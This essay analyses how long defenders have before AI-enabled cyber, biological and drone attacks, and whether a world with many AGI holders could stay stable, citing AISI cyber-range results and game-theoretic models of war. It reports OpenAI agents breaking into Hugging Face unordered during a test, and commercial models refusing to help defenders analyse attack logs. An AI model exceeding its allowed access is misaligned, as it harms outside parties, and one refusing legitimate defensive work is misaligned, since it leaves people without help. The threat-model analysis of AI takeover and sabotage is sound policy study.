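After Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated company network in April 2026, the institute built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs.

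In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the test network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. This casts doubt on Toner's second way of lengthening the buffer, because AISI is as well placed as anyone to forecast hacking ability. The success rate also went from 0% to 100% between one model and the next, so forecasters had no gradual rise to notice. And an institute that needs five months to build a harder test can take most of a four-to-seven-month buffer to find out that the buffer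 has begun.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons to interpret the test cautiously. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. The network was small, lacked recent patches, and had no real users or cloud services. It had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended. However, AISI, quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because more computing or human guidance could improve them.

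The 15 hours are therefore only part of the time a real attack would take. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that an attacker would also have to get into the network and avoid or outrun anyone defending it. Someone renting the model would have to get past its safeguards too. Nobody has measured how long all this takes. The one month in the table above may be too long for a weak target and much too short for a strong one.

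Someone with an equally capable open-weight model would have no such safeguards to get past. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports a British forecast that such models may appear in 2027. This fits the measured lag of four to seven months. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so at that lag an open-weight model would match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027.

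The first open-weight success could come sooner than the lag suggests, because AISI's figure compares typical performance. Kimi K3 succeeded once on the easier network in July 2026, about three months after Mythos Preview first did. It was much less reliable than a newer version of Mythos Preview, which had succeeded in six out of ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI also found that Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 tests of attacking known flaws, whereas the leading models did so in 20 on average. But for an attacker who needs only an occasional success against weak targets, the lag is closer to three months than to seven.

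### Finding, exploiting and patching flaws

The adaptation buffer applies to a whole class of attacks. Attackers and defenders also race over each software flaw, and this much faster race begins when the flaw becomes known. Mandiant, Google's security company, found that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and 2019, and five days in 2023. Defenders were much slower. Verizon's 2025 review of data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in the equipment that connects their networks to the internet, and fully fixed only 54% of them during the year.

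The two figures cover different sets of flaws, so the 27-day difference is only a rough guide. But it suggests that attackers were often ahead of defenders before AI contributed much, and that many networks take longer than the assumed one month to patch.

AI should make this race faster. In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) have warned that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack. Uren expects everyone to have a model like Mythos on a desktop computer eventually, so he concludes that governments should concentrate on tightening security, which he admits will be "a heavy lift", rather than on restricting models.

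Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now wants organisations to fix flaws within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. A median fix time of 32 days is far longer than that. The centre advises owners to disconnect old systems from the internet if nobody can patch or monitor them properly. Disconnection can cut a defence time of 24 months to an afternoon, but owners lose the functions that relied on the connection.

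### The Hugging Face intrusion

During an internal test of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models. The dates of the attack are unusually well known, though it did not involve a malcontent, since nobody had ordered it. The following timeline comes from OpenAI's August 2026 report and press coverage.

| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
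|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The models attack | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this | 10 |

ORF Middle East, a policy institute, dates the hack itself to 16 July, which is probably a confusion with the disclosure.

The attack was over before the public heard of it, and identifying the attacker took about twice as long as disclosing the attack. Identification might have taken much longer if OpenAI had not come forward. A malcontent would keep quiet, and a victim who does not know whom to blame cannot retaliate, so deterrence depends on identifying the attacker quickly as well as correctly.

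The investigation also shows how safeguards can slow the defence. The models left more than 17,000 entries in Hugging Face's logs, too many for its staff to read quickly. ORF Middle East reports that leading commercial models refused to analyse the entries because they were full of attack code. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

So far, societies have survived such attacks without much difficulty. An AI-assisted attack in late 2026 took down some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days, according to Engadget. This was presumably hard on people waiting for money, but it was temporary. Hacking would cause a catastrophe only if the damage lasted longer than defenders needed to recover, or if it hit many essential systems at once.

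### Biology

Part of the defence against a biological attack cannot start until the attack does, because vaccine makers cannot design a vaccine against an unknown pathogen before somebody has identified it. They can design vaccines against known pathogens in advance, and the United States holds enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population.

Covid-19 is the best guide to how long the response takes. The table compares what happened with targets that health organisations had at the time or have adopted since.

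| Step | Covid-19 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the outbreak | About three weeks from the first confirmed illness to the first official report | 7 days |
| Authorising a vaccine | 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome | 100 days |
| Vaccinating the world | Most countries missed the target | 70% of every country by mid-2022 |

The 100-day target comes from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. It includes being ready to manufacture on a large scale. Meeting the target would be a great achievement, but 100 days might still be too slow. If infections double every five days and nothing slows the spread, they grow about a millionfold in that time.

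The American company Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genome. Trials, manufacturing and official review took up most of the other 324 days before Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved at most two days. AI might shorten trials by picking better candidates, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether vaccinated people fell ill.

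Distributing Covid-19 vaccines after authorisation was also slow. At the end of 2021, more than a year after the first authorisation, fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had received a dose.

Other biological defences work against many pathogens, so people can put them in place during the adaptation buffer. Toner's examples include stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Buterin's air filters are another example. These defences would have to contain an outbreak until a vaccine arrived.

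Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that could help novices make known pathogens. If open-weight models trail in biology by four months, the average lag Epoch AI finds across many skills, the buffer ended by the end of 2026, and probably before that year began. But nobody has published a comparable measurement of the lag in biology, and Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave novices little help in the laboratory. The difficulty of laboratory work also adds to the attack time, as it did for Aum.

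### Drones

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly a lopsided balance between attack and defence can change when both sides are trying hard. Russia began launching long-range Shahed attack drones in the autumn of 2022. Each costs about $35,000, by outside estimates. A Patriot interceptor missile costs roughly $4 million, so a defender who fires two at each drone spends about $230 for every dollar the attacker spends.

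By 2025 Ukraine was mass-producing small interceptor drones at reported prices of a few thousand dollars each. Using two at $3,000 each costs the defender 17 cents for every dollar the attacker spends. These prices exclude radars, crews and misses, so the defender's real advantage is smaller. Slow drones are also easier to hit than missiles. Still, the cost of stopping a drone fell more than a thousandfold.

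That took nearly three years. Small changes were much faster, and front-line units on both sides often altered their software or radio equipment within weeks to overcome new jamming. Ukraine survived the wait because it could use guns, jamming and expensive missiles in the meantime, and because the drones arrived over months rather than all at once. A society facing a single large attack would have only the defences it already had that day.

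Even when an attack takes a long time to prepare, defenders benefit only if they use that time to prepare too. On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged bombers at air bases deep inside Russia. President Zelensky said the operation had taken about a year and a half to prepare. Russia had been fighting drones for years and could have sheltered its aircraft in less time than that, but it did not know it needed to.

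### When AI speeds up both sides

Buterin stresses that defenders will have AI too, and AISI notes that security teams using recent models have already reported large advances in finding flaws. Toner mentions a stronger claim, that the newest AI can always defend against anything less advanced. She thinks this works to some extent in some cases. One of her readers warned that "automation isn't automatic", so using better AI for defence still takes preparation.

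Defence time has two parts. Defenders must find a remedy, which takes *F* months, and then install it wherever people need it, which takes *I* months. The attacker must plan, which takes *A* months, and do any physical work, which takes *P* months. If AI makes the thinking on both sides *s* times faster and changes nothing else, and *L* is the lag, the vulnerable period is

*F*/*s* + *I* − *L* − *A*/*s* − *P*.

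Suppose a defence takes six months to find and 18 to install, while a purely digital attack takes one month to plan and the attackers start seven months after the defenders. Without AI, the vulnerable period is 16 months. If AI makes both sides think ten times faster but installation still takes 18 months, the period falls to 11.5 months. Equal acceleration helps whichever side has more thinking to do, which in this case is the defenders.

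After that, faster thinking hardly matters. As *s* grows, the vulnerable period approaches *I* − *L* − *P*, which is 11 months in the example. The defenders are safe only if installing the remedy takes less time than the lag and the attacker's physical work combined, however clever the AI on both sides.

AI can therefore speed up defence as much as attack and still leave defenders too late. The claim that it speeds up both equally is most convincing for software that updates itself, such as phones and web browsers, because a company can send a fix to a billion devices in days. Hospital equipment and power stations are the least convincing case, because their owners have to test a change, wait for a planned shutdown and sometimes get a regulator's approval. In hacking, *P* is close to zero, so defenders have only the lag to cover these delays. Biological and drone attacks give defenders more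 time, since the attacker also has to make something.

Robots could eventually speed up physical work for both attackers and defenders. That should favour defenders, because the large holders would own far more robots, but robots would not speed up budget negotiations or disputes over who pays for the filters in a rented building. Emergencies can greatly speed up official decisions. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines in less than a year, when vaccines had often taken a decade. But the pandemic had already begun, and an adaptation buffer is useful only if governments act with similar urgency before an emergency starts.

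Much of the knowledge defenders need is already available. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, acknowledged that none of his advice after the Zero Energy test was new, and said that the tools to protect Britain from AI-assisted attacks already exist. For many networks, *F* is therefore already zero, so even a superhuman AI could not reduce it.

The organisations slowest to install security fixes matter most when the attacker can choose the target. If 95% of 10,000 organisations install a fix within a month, 500 are still vulnerable. A thief would be satisfied with any of them, but an attacker who wants a catastrophe needs the 500 to include enough of the hospitals, power companies and water suppliers that other people depend on. These often have the oldest equipment.

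## How long a balance among many holders could last

A world with many holders has to get through every year without a successful attack. A late defence does no harm in a year when nobody attacks, but even a small risk from each holder adds up over the years. Herd thinks such a world would last only a few years. This is the most specific claim in his argument, and he offers no calculation to support it.

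### A hundred AGIs in balance

In another discussion on LessWrong, a commenter asked Herd to consider a world with about a hundred AGIs. Most governments would have one, as might some companies and rich individuals, and ordinary people could rent one with limits on how they could adjust its values. No AGI would have more than half of the world's power, and ideally none would have more than a fifth. Any one of them could in theory destroy everything, but the others would oppose it. They would also know one another's strength almost perfectly, so the weaker side in a dispute would give way before any fighting.

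Herd replied that he wished this were true, but that a hundred-way balance would be "too unstable to last more than a few years". He expected some of the hundred to become superintelligent quickly, because every holder would want a smarter AI, whether to do good or to defend itself. Even holders who had agreed not to develop weapons would think it sensible to plan some, and probably to build a few as a deterrent.

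He also expected attack to be easier than defence, because blowing things up is easier than building things that resist explosions. The hundred holders would have different ideologies, and even well-meaning ones might fight to take control of the future before someone else did. An attacker who could hide or blame someone else could set two rivals against each other.

Herd described some of this as science fiction and hoped he was wrong. His reasons suggest that the balance would be fragile, but none of them implies a particular length of time, and a fragile balance could last for 50 years.

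### What "a few years" requires

A simple model shows how dangerous the holders would have to be. Suppose *N* holders act independently and each has the same hazard *h*, the probability per year that it makes a successful catastrophic attack. The chance that the balance survives *t* years is

(1 − *h*)^(*Nt*).

The half-life is the time it takes for that chance to fall to 50%.

| Holders | Hazard of 0.01% a year each | Hazard of 0.1% | Hazard of 1% |
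|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 770 years | 77 years | 7.7 years |
| 100 | 69 years | 7 years | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 7 years | 8 months | 25 days |

A balance among a hundred holders has a half-life of three years if each holder's annual hazard is about 0.23%, or roughly one successful attack per holder every 430 years. So Herd's claim doesn't require the holders to be reckless. The balance could also fail long before or after its half-life. With a half-life of seven years, it has a 10% chance of failing within about 13 months and a 10% chance of lasting more than 23 years.

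Nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent. By 2026, the nuclear-armed states had possessed them for roughly 500 years combined, and none had used one in war since 1945. If each state had a 1% chance of doing so in any given year, the probability of such a record would be less than 1%. It would be 32% if the yearly chance were 0.23%, and 61% if it were 0.1%. The record is good evidence against a yearly chance as high as 1%, but it hardly helps us distinguish 0.23% from 0.1%. A balance among a hundred holders as careful as the nuclear powers might therefore last only a few years.

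A balance among more holders does not always end sooner. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses a related model for a world in which biotechnology gives thousands or millions of people the power to end technical civilisation. The model's median survival time is decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about how people behave. If a million people had that power and the half-life were 50 years, each person's chance of ending civilisation would be only about one in 72 million a year. Herd's balance among a hundred holders would end sooner because his argument implies a much higher yearly risk from each of them.

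Holders will also differ in hazard. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) accounts for this by counting a holder with *k* times the usual hazard as *k* holders. Suppose 99 holders have a hazard of 0.1% and one has a hazard of 5%. That one counts as 50, so there are in effect 149 holders, and the half-life falls from 6.9 years to 4.7. Disarming the dangerous one would reduce the total hazard as much as disarming 50 of the others.

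### Why a calm start proves little

A balance can look safest shortly before it fails. Suppose there are five holders in the first year, the number doubles every year, and each holder has a hazard of 0.1%.

| Year | Holders | Chance of failing that year, if it hasn't already | Chance that the balance survives to the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 20 | 2% | 97% |
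| 5 | 80 | 8% | 86% |
| 7 | 320 | 27% | 53% |
| 8 | 640 | 47% | 28% |
| 9 | 1,280 | 72% | 8% |

After five years people would probably have seen no attack, and many would conclude that the sceptics had been right. Four years later the balance would almost certainly have failed, although no holder had become more dangerous. The result would be much the same if the number of holders stayed at five and each one's hazard doubled every year, for instance because AI kept finding better means of attack.

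The early years also provide very little evidence about *h*. With five holders, the chance of five quiet years is 98% if *h* is 0.1% and 78% if it is 1%. Someone who initially thought the two values equally likely should, after five such years, favour the lower one by only 56 to 44.

Experience could instead lower the hazard, as leaders learn to handle crises and defenders install better equipment. If a hundred holders each start with an annual hazard of 0.1%, and it falls by a fifth every year, the balance has a 61% chance of lasting forever. If they each start at 1%, the chance is less than 1% at the same rate of learning, because the balance probably fails before they have learned enough. As long as the number of holders doubles every year, each holder's hazard has to halve every year to keep the total risk constant.

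### When one holder's risk depends on another's

The model assumes that holders attack independently, but the same crisis may tempt many of them at once. Suppose that one year in ten brings a crisis in which each of a hundred holders has a 1% hazard, and that the other nine years are safe. Each holder's average hazard is still 0.1% a year, but the half-life rises from 7 years to 11, because attacks tend to fall in the same years and the world can be destroyed only once. However, the safe years provide no information about how dangerous a crisis would be.

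Uncertainty about *h* has a similar effect. If *h* is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, a hundred holders have a 45% chance of surviving ten years. Using the average of the two, about 0.5%, would give a chance below 1%. A single best guess at the hazard can therefore make the long-run outlook seem much worse than it is.

It matters more whether *h* changes with the number of holders. One reader of Herd's post argued that more holders make everyone safer, because an aggressor then faces a larger coalition of peaceful ones. Herd's fear of pre-emption implies the opposite, since each new holder gives the others one more rival to fear. Suppose nine holders each have a hazard of 0.1% a year, and their number grows to a hundred. If each holder's hazard is inversely proportional to the number of holders, the half-life stays at 77 years. If it is directly proportional, the half-life drops to about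 seven months.

Nobody has measured whether *h* rises or falls. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, in which extra rivals discourage attack, supports the reader's view for holders who want to rule. But a holder who wants only destruction has no reason to care how many rivals would survive to rule.

### The incentive to strike first

Peace cannot be stable in Herd's prisoner's dilemma, but it is an equilibrium in a stag hunt, meaning nobody gains by attacking as long as everybody expects the others to hold back.

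In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein describes a stag hunt in which AI and humanity each decide whether to limit a war. The same payoffs can describe two holders deciding whether to strike.

| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.4 | 0 |
| Strike | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A holder with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to strike. Changing the 0.3 to 0.5 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, since striking is then better in both columns.

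A hundred holders would presumably include some with each set of payoffs, and even the peaceful ones would have more to fear than in a world of two. If an attack by any one of 99 rivals would ruin a holder who waited, a 0.7% chance of each rival attacking is enough to give that holder a 50% chance of ruin. Peace is still an equilibrium in this larger stag hunt, but much less suspicion of each rival would destroy it.

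The objection that real contests have many rounds relies on the threat of retaliation. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains when that threat fails. He imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone, however long they expect to be neighbours, because a dead man can't retaliate. This supports Herd, provided that an AGI attack would eliminate its victims as completely.

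Fearon also works out how large the advantage of striking first must be before peace becomes impossible. Suppose that whichever of two holders strikes first has a 70% chance of winning, and that a war costs each of them the equivalent of 15% of everything at stake. Striking first is worth 70 − 15 = 55% to either one. A stable peace would have to give each of them at least 55%, which adds up to more than there is. If striking first gave only a 60% chance of winning, each would need 45%, and they could still agree. In general, no stable division exists if

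*p*_first − *p*_second > *c*_A + *c*_B.

The terms on the left are one side's chances of winning if it strikes first or second, and those on the right are the two sides' costs.

Fearon thought that first-strike advantages had probably made war more likely in a few cases, though not by making attack the best choice whatever the other side did. He also noted that some technologies make wars more decisive without favouring the side that strikes first. Such technologies raise the risk of total defeat, which can make states that care mainly about survival less willing to fight. An AI weapon that was as likely to destroy its user as its target might prolong the balance among cautious holders.

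### Promises that a stronger holder would break

Two holders can go to war even if neither has an advantage in striking first. Fearon calls the cause a commitment problem. There is a deal that both would prefer to war, but at least one of them will later have a reason to break it.

Suppose holder A has a 60% chance of beating holder B, and each would lose 15% of the total in a war, whoever wins, as before. War is then worth 60 − 15 = 45% to A and 40 − 15 = 25% to B. Any split that gives A between 45% and 75% is better for both than war, so they should easily be able to agree.

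But suppose B's AI is improving faster, and in two years B will have an 80% chance of winning. War will then be worth 65% to B, so B will not leave A more than 35%. B can promise today to leave A half, but nobody could enforce that promise once B was stronger. If most of what they are dividing lies in the future, A prefers war now to any later share below 45%, so it attacks, even though both sides would have been better off if B could have made a binding promise.

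Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. In Powell's model, war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. If holder A has a 60% chance of winning and *d* is 15%, war is worth 0.60 × 0.85 = 51% of the prize to A. A patient holder prefers war now if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d* / (1 − *d*).

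| Share of the prize that war destroys | Fall in the chance of winning that makes war worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 5 percentage points |
| 15% | More than 18 points |
| 30% | More than 43 points |
| 50% | More than 100 points, which is impossible |

In this model, no shift in power could make a preventive war worthwhile if war would destroy half of everything. Nuclear weapons help keep the peace between rivals whose strength is changing in roughly this way. Herd's claim that an attacker with AGI could survive and prosper amounts to saying that *d* would be small. A quick victory that left factories and cities intact would make holders far more sensitive to small changes in their rivals' strength.

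The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If B's chance of winning rises by one point a month, the two sides can keep adjusting their deal, and B can offer A enough at each step to stay peaceful. If it rises by 30 points before they can renegotiate, B cannot credibly offer enough. Goldstein expects AI to cause such sudden shifts by gaining new abilities abruptly and by recursively improving itself. He writes about conflict between AI and humanity, but the reasoning applies equally well to two holders.

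Limits on self-improvement could be hard to negotiate for the same reason. Goldstein points out that any compromise that lets a side improve a little also makes it a little more powerful. Powell's analysis suggests that small concessions needn't lead to war if each one shifts the balance only slightly. The danger comes from a concession that shifts it sharply, such as one that gives an army control of a mountain pass. Full automation of AI research might cause a similar shift, because a holder who reached it could suddenly start to improve much faster.

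*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's ideas to governments. It argues that a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. No other country could then make it keep its earlier promises. Rivals might therefore attack before it succeeded, even if they would gladly have accepted its superintelligence in return for a guaranteed share of the benefits.

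Powell adds a reason for war that requires no shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a holder may prefer one war to paying forever. Suppose A gets half of the total in peace but must spend a tenth of the total on weapons to keep it. That leaves A with 40%, less than the 45% it could expect from war. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship.

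With a hundred holders, saving resources on deterrence is a weaker reason to attack than it seems. A holder that eliminates one rival still needs almost as many resources to deter the other 98, so it saves much only if it defeats nearly all of them.

### A growing total and gains from trade

In the comments on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a reader suggested planning to share the enormous wealth that AGI could create. Herd agreed that dividing rapidly growing wealth more or less fairly would reduce the urge to strike first, at least among a few holders. He did not expect it to restrain every malcontent if AGI kept spreading.

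Growth alone doesn't change the comparison between peace and war. Suppose peace would give holder A 40% of the total and war would be worth 45%. If the total grows a hundredfold, both are worth a hundred times as much, and war is still worth more to A. This holds as long as the winner's own AI and robots could produce the same growth without the losers.

Peace becomes more attractive if the holders produce more together than the winner could alone. In this example, cooperation would have to make the total at least 12.5% larger, since 40% of 1.125 is 0.45. Today cooperation adds far more than that, because no country makes everything it uses, and a war would cut the winner off from suppliers it couldn't easily replace. Herd thinks this restraint will disappear once an AGI can improve itself and run factories that build more factories. Most holders are far from that point, because the last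 few parts, above all the chips, would be hard to make without outside help. Trade should therefore restrain small holders for longer than large ones.

Growth also helps if people have modest wishes. Suppose a holder's satisfaction rises with the square root of its wealth, so it needs four times as much wealth to be twice as satisfied. In Powell's version of the example, this holder would accept any peaceful share above 31%, while a holder who valued every extra unit equally would insist on 51%. People who mainly want comfort and safety for themselves and their families should be easy to satisfy in a very rich world.

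Herd is more worried about people who care mainly about the distant future. They might consider even a terrible war minor compared with deciding how everyone lives for the next million years. Sharing wealth would do little to satisfy such a person if they wanted nobody to live differently.

### The conditions of nuclear deterrence

Herd says that the nuclear standoff is fairly similar to his scenario, and that the world has survived it so far with only nine participants. Nuclear deterrence relies on having few parties, knowing who attacked, and being able to retaliate. It also requires leaders who want to live, and some malcontents may not.

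Nine states form 36 pairs, each with its own disputes and possible misunderstandings, while a hundred holders form 4,950. Diplomats can watch 36 relationships closely and set up direct lines of communication between the most dangerous pairs, but nobody could give thousands the same attention. Many of the pairs would have no quarrel, since a company in Brazil may have little reason to fear a government in Central Asia. The number of pairs therefore overstates the difficulty, but a crisis could still start in many more ways.

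Victims can usually tell where a missile came from, but a cyberattack, a disease or a swarm of small drones may leave no evidence of who sent it. Deterrence can survive some uncertainty. If an attack would gain the attacker 10 units and retaliation would lose it 100, a 10% chance of being identified is enough to cancel the gain. But if investigators name the right holder only 70% of the time, three in ten retaliatory strikes hit an innocent party, who may then strike back. A hostile holder could exploit such mistakes to start a war between two rivals, then wait for them to weaken each other.

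Having many holders helps most by making retaliation more likely. If a first strike has a 99% chance of disabling each of 99 rivals, independently of the others, the attacker has only a 37% chance of disabling them all. Those odds would strongly discourage an attacker who wanted to live. Herd accepted that nuclear deterrence might become stronger with more parties because mutual destruction would be more certain.

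The 37% figure depends on the rivals having different weaknesses. If all 99 run similar AI on similar chips, one flaw could disable them all. To retaliate, a surviving rival also needs a target. Nuclear powers have cities and industries they can't move, but a small group hidden among other people might offer no target that a decent government would be willing to destroy.

The existing nuclear arsenals would also remain, at least at first. A holder who defeated every rival AI would still have to prevent nuclear retaliation, which the essay on AI and war suggests superintelligence might make possible. Until some holder could do this with confidence, a government that openly tried to rule the world would risk the destruction of its own country, so its leaders could not be as sure of surviving as Herd expects the first attacker to be. Once others suspected that a holder would soon be able to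 prevent retaliation, they would have a strong reason to attack first.

### Yielding in advance, or merging

The commenter who proposed a hundred AGIs expected weaker holders to give way before a fight, because both sides would know who would win. This fits the basic model of bargaining, in which war wastes resources that the two sides could have divided. But the prediction depends on both sides agreeing about their chances of winning.

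If each side would lose the equivalent of 15% of the total by going to war, two holders can find a deal only if their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 130%. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately, while Russian leaders were almost certain that Russia would win. If "almost certain" meant 95%, the estimates added up to 145%. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved, but it couldn't prove this to the Russians without revealing how it planned to win.

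Holders of AGI would have the same reason for secrecy. The essay on AI and war points out that governments can count tanks and estimate the size of data centres from satellite images, but can't see which algorithms are running inside. AI might be much better than people at inferring a rival's strength, as the commenter assumed, but the rival's AI would also be better at hiding it. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

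Another commenter in the same discussion predicted that the hundred would immediately merge. The commenter argued that war is wasteful, so some deal is always better than fighting, and that advanced technology should make it easy for AI systems to inspect each other and agree to pursue a mixture of their holders' aims. Each holder's aims would be weighted by how much power it brought.

Herd asked what would happen if the deal that reflected everyone's power left everyone dead except the first to act. He also doubted that holders could check whether a later version of a rival's AI would keep the bargain, since such systems would be too complicated to predict by reading their code. The commenter conceded that one party might dominate the merger, depending on how military technology developed and how much people cared about deaths in the near term. But he thought people were very unlikely to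 care less about those deaths than about owning the whole future.

A merger might well work between a few governments that already trust one another, but a single holdout would leave a merger of a hundred holders incomplete. The merged group would then face the same danger from outside, though with far more power to deal with it.

Yielding and merging would both shorten the balance if they worked. A holder who keeps gaining concessions eventually dominates the rest, and a merged group replaces many independent holders with one. If the hundred holders merged within three years, the balance would end as soon as Herd predicts, but without the predicted catastrophe.

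### Punishing aggressors together

Joint punishment of an aggressor would best preserve the balance. If a hundred holders have equal power, an aggressor has 1% of the total, and an alliance of ten others is ten times as strong. Even an aggressor at the commenter's preferred limit, a fifth of the world's power, would face opponents with four times as much. European states often fought in coalitions to stop one state from dominating the continent, and no state dominated it permanently.

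Members of such an alliance would be tempted to leave the fighting to others, since everyone benefits from stopping an aggressor but only those who fight suffer the losses. With nine holders, each can see that its own contribution matters, but with a hundred, any one can stay out and hope that the other 98 are enough to stop the aggressor. Automatic commitments would help, such as standing orders for every holder's AI to resist an attack on any member, but they could also turn a false accusation into a world war.

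The alliance also needs time to act. It can defeat an aggressor who conquers one neighbour after another, but it may not survive a strike that disables most of its members in a day. Having many members would give no protection against a single attack that was catastrophic in itself, such as the release of a very deadly disease, and retaliating afterwards might not save anyone.

Alliances could also reduce the number of independent decisions. If the hundred formed two blocs of 50, the two blocs' leaders might deter each other much as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Each bloc would still have to make sure that none of its own members was secretly preparing an attack. Herd accepted that people might be able to prevent hostile self-improvement indefinitely, but only if they were willing to live with universal surveillance.

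## What could make the balance last longer

Universal surveillance is the most drastic remedy proposed for a world with many holders. Milder ones would each change the number of holders, the hazard each holder poses, or the time defenders need to prepare. If holders act independently, the yearly risk is roughly the number of holders multiplied by their average yearly hazard, so halving either one roughly doubles how long the balance is likely to last.

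### Keeping the holders few

In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, Herd looks for a way to stop the number of holders growing (premise 3). He expects governments to take control of AGI once they see it as a route to power, and then to keep others from getting it. He thinks they could do this without nationalising any companies, and imagines two officials visiting each leading developer, asking politely to follow its progress, and probably mentioning the legal consequences of refusing. He thinks American laws on military technology are already broad enough for this, but he relied on chatbots for legal advice and invites experts to correct him.

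The United States and China could then cooperate to stop everyone else. They would offer other countries a share of the wealth AGI creates, and use AI to spy on unauthorised projects and break into their software. Herd thinks the two countries' lead in precision weapons and intelligence might let them enforce such a treaty, depending on how much intrusion and force the rest of the world would tolerate.

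His model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than fifty years later, nine countries have them. Of those nine, only India, Pakistan and North Korea clearly got them after 1970, because Israel probably had a weapon by then. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

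The treaty is only part of the reason for this. Many countries lacked the means to build a bomb, and others relied on American protection. But the record does show that rivals can cooperate for decades to keep a weapon from third parties.

Governments have been less successful with other technologies. Herd writes that they moderately slowed the spread of missiles but failed to control cryptography. An AI model is more like cryptography than uranium.

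| | Enriched uranium | A trained AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Making more | Every bomb needs many more kilograms | Copying the file costs almost nothing |
| Moving it | Detectors can pick up radiation | The file fits on a disk drive |
| Theft | The owner can find that some is missing | The owner still has the original |
| Amount needed over time | Hardly changes | Computing needed for a given capability falls every year |

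Herd accepts that software and techniques are much harder to contain, and that a treaty would have to start early and would work less well if AGI needed little computing power. His plan could also make the race between Washington and Beijing more hostile. Cutting the number of holders from a hundred to nine would make the balance last about eleven times as long, but nearly all of that gain would disappear if the nine feared one another enough to raise each one's hazard tenfold. Herd still suspects that government control may be "the best of a bad set of options".

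### Threatening to sabotage rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence between the few large holders, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the rest, its rivals would disable the project before it was finished. Every state would expect this, so none would try. The researchers believe this already describes relations between the leading AI powers. The proposal targets premise 4, since a government could not complete its AI's self-improvement undisturbed, and it would also prevent most pivotal acts.

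The threat has several levels. A state would start by spying on a rival's project, then secretly spoil its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, first by hacking and then with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to agree on these levels in advance, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war, and to build large data centres far from cities. They doubt that a state could protect its project by building the data centre underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and would cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

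Critics doubt that a state would know when to act. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but a saboteur has to act on partial evidence, before the rival succeeds. A data centre looks much the same from a satellite whether its chips are serving customers or running automated researchers. Spies and inspectors would learn more, but possibly too late. If the rival's AI doubled in capability every two months, a report six months old would describe a system an eighth as capable as the current one.

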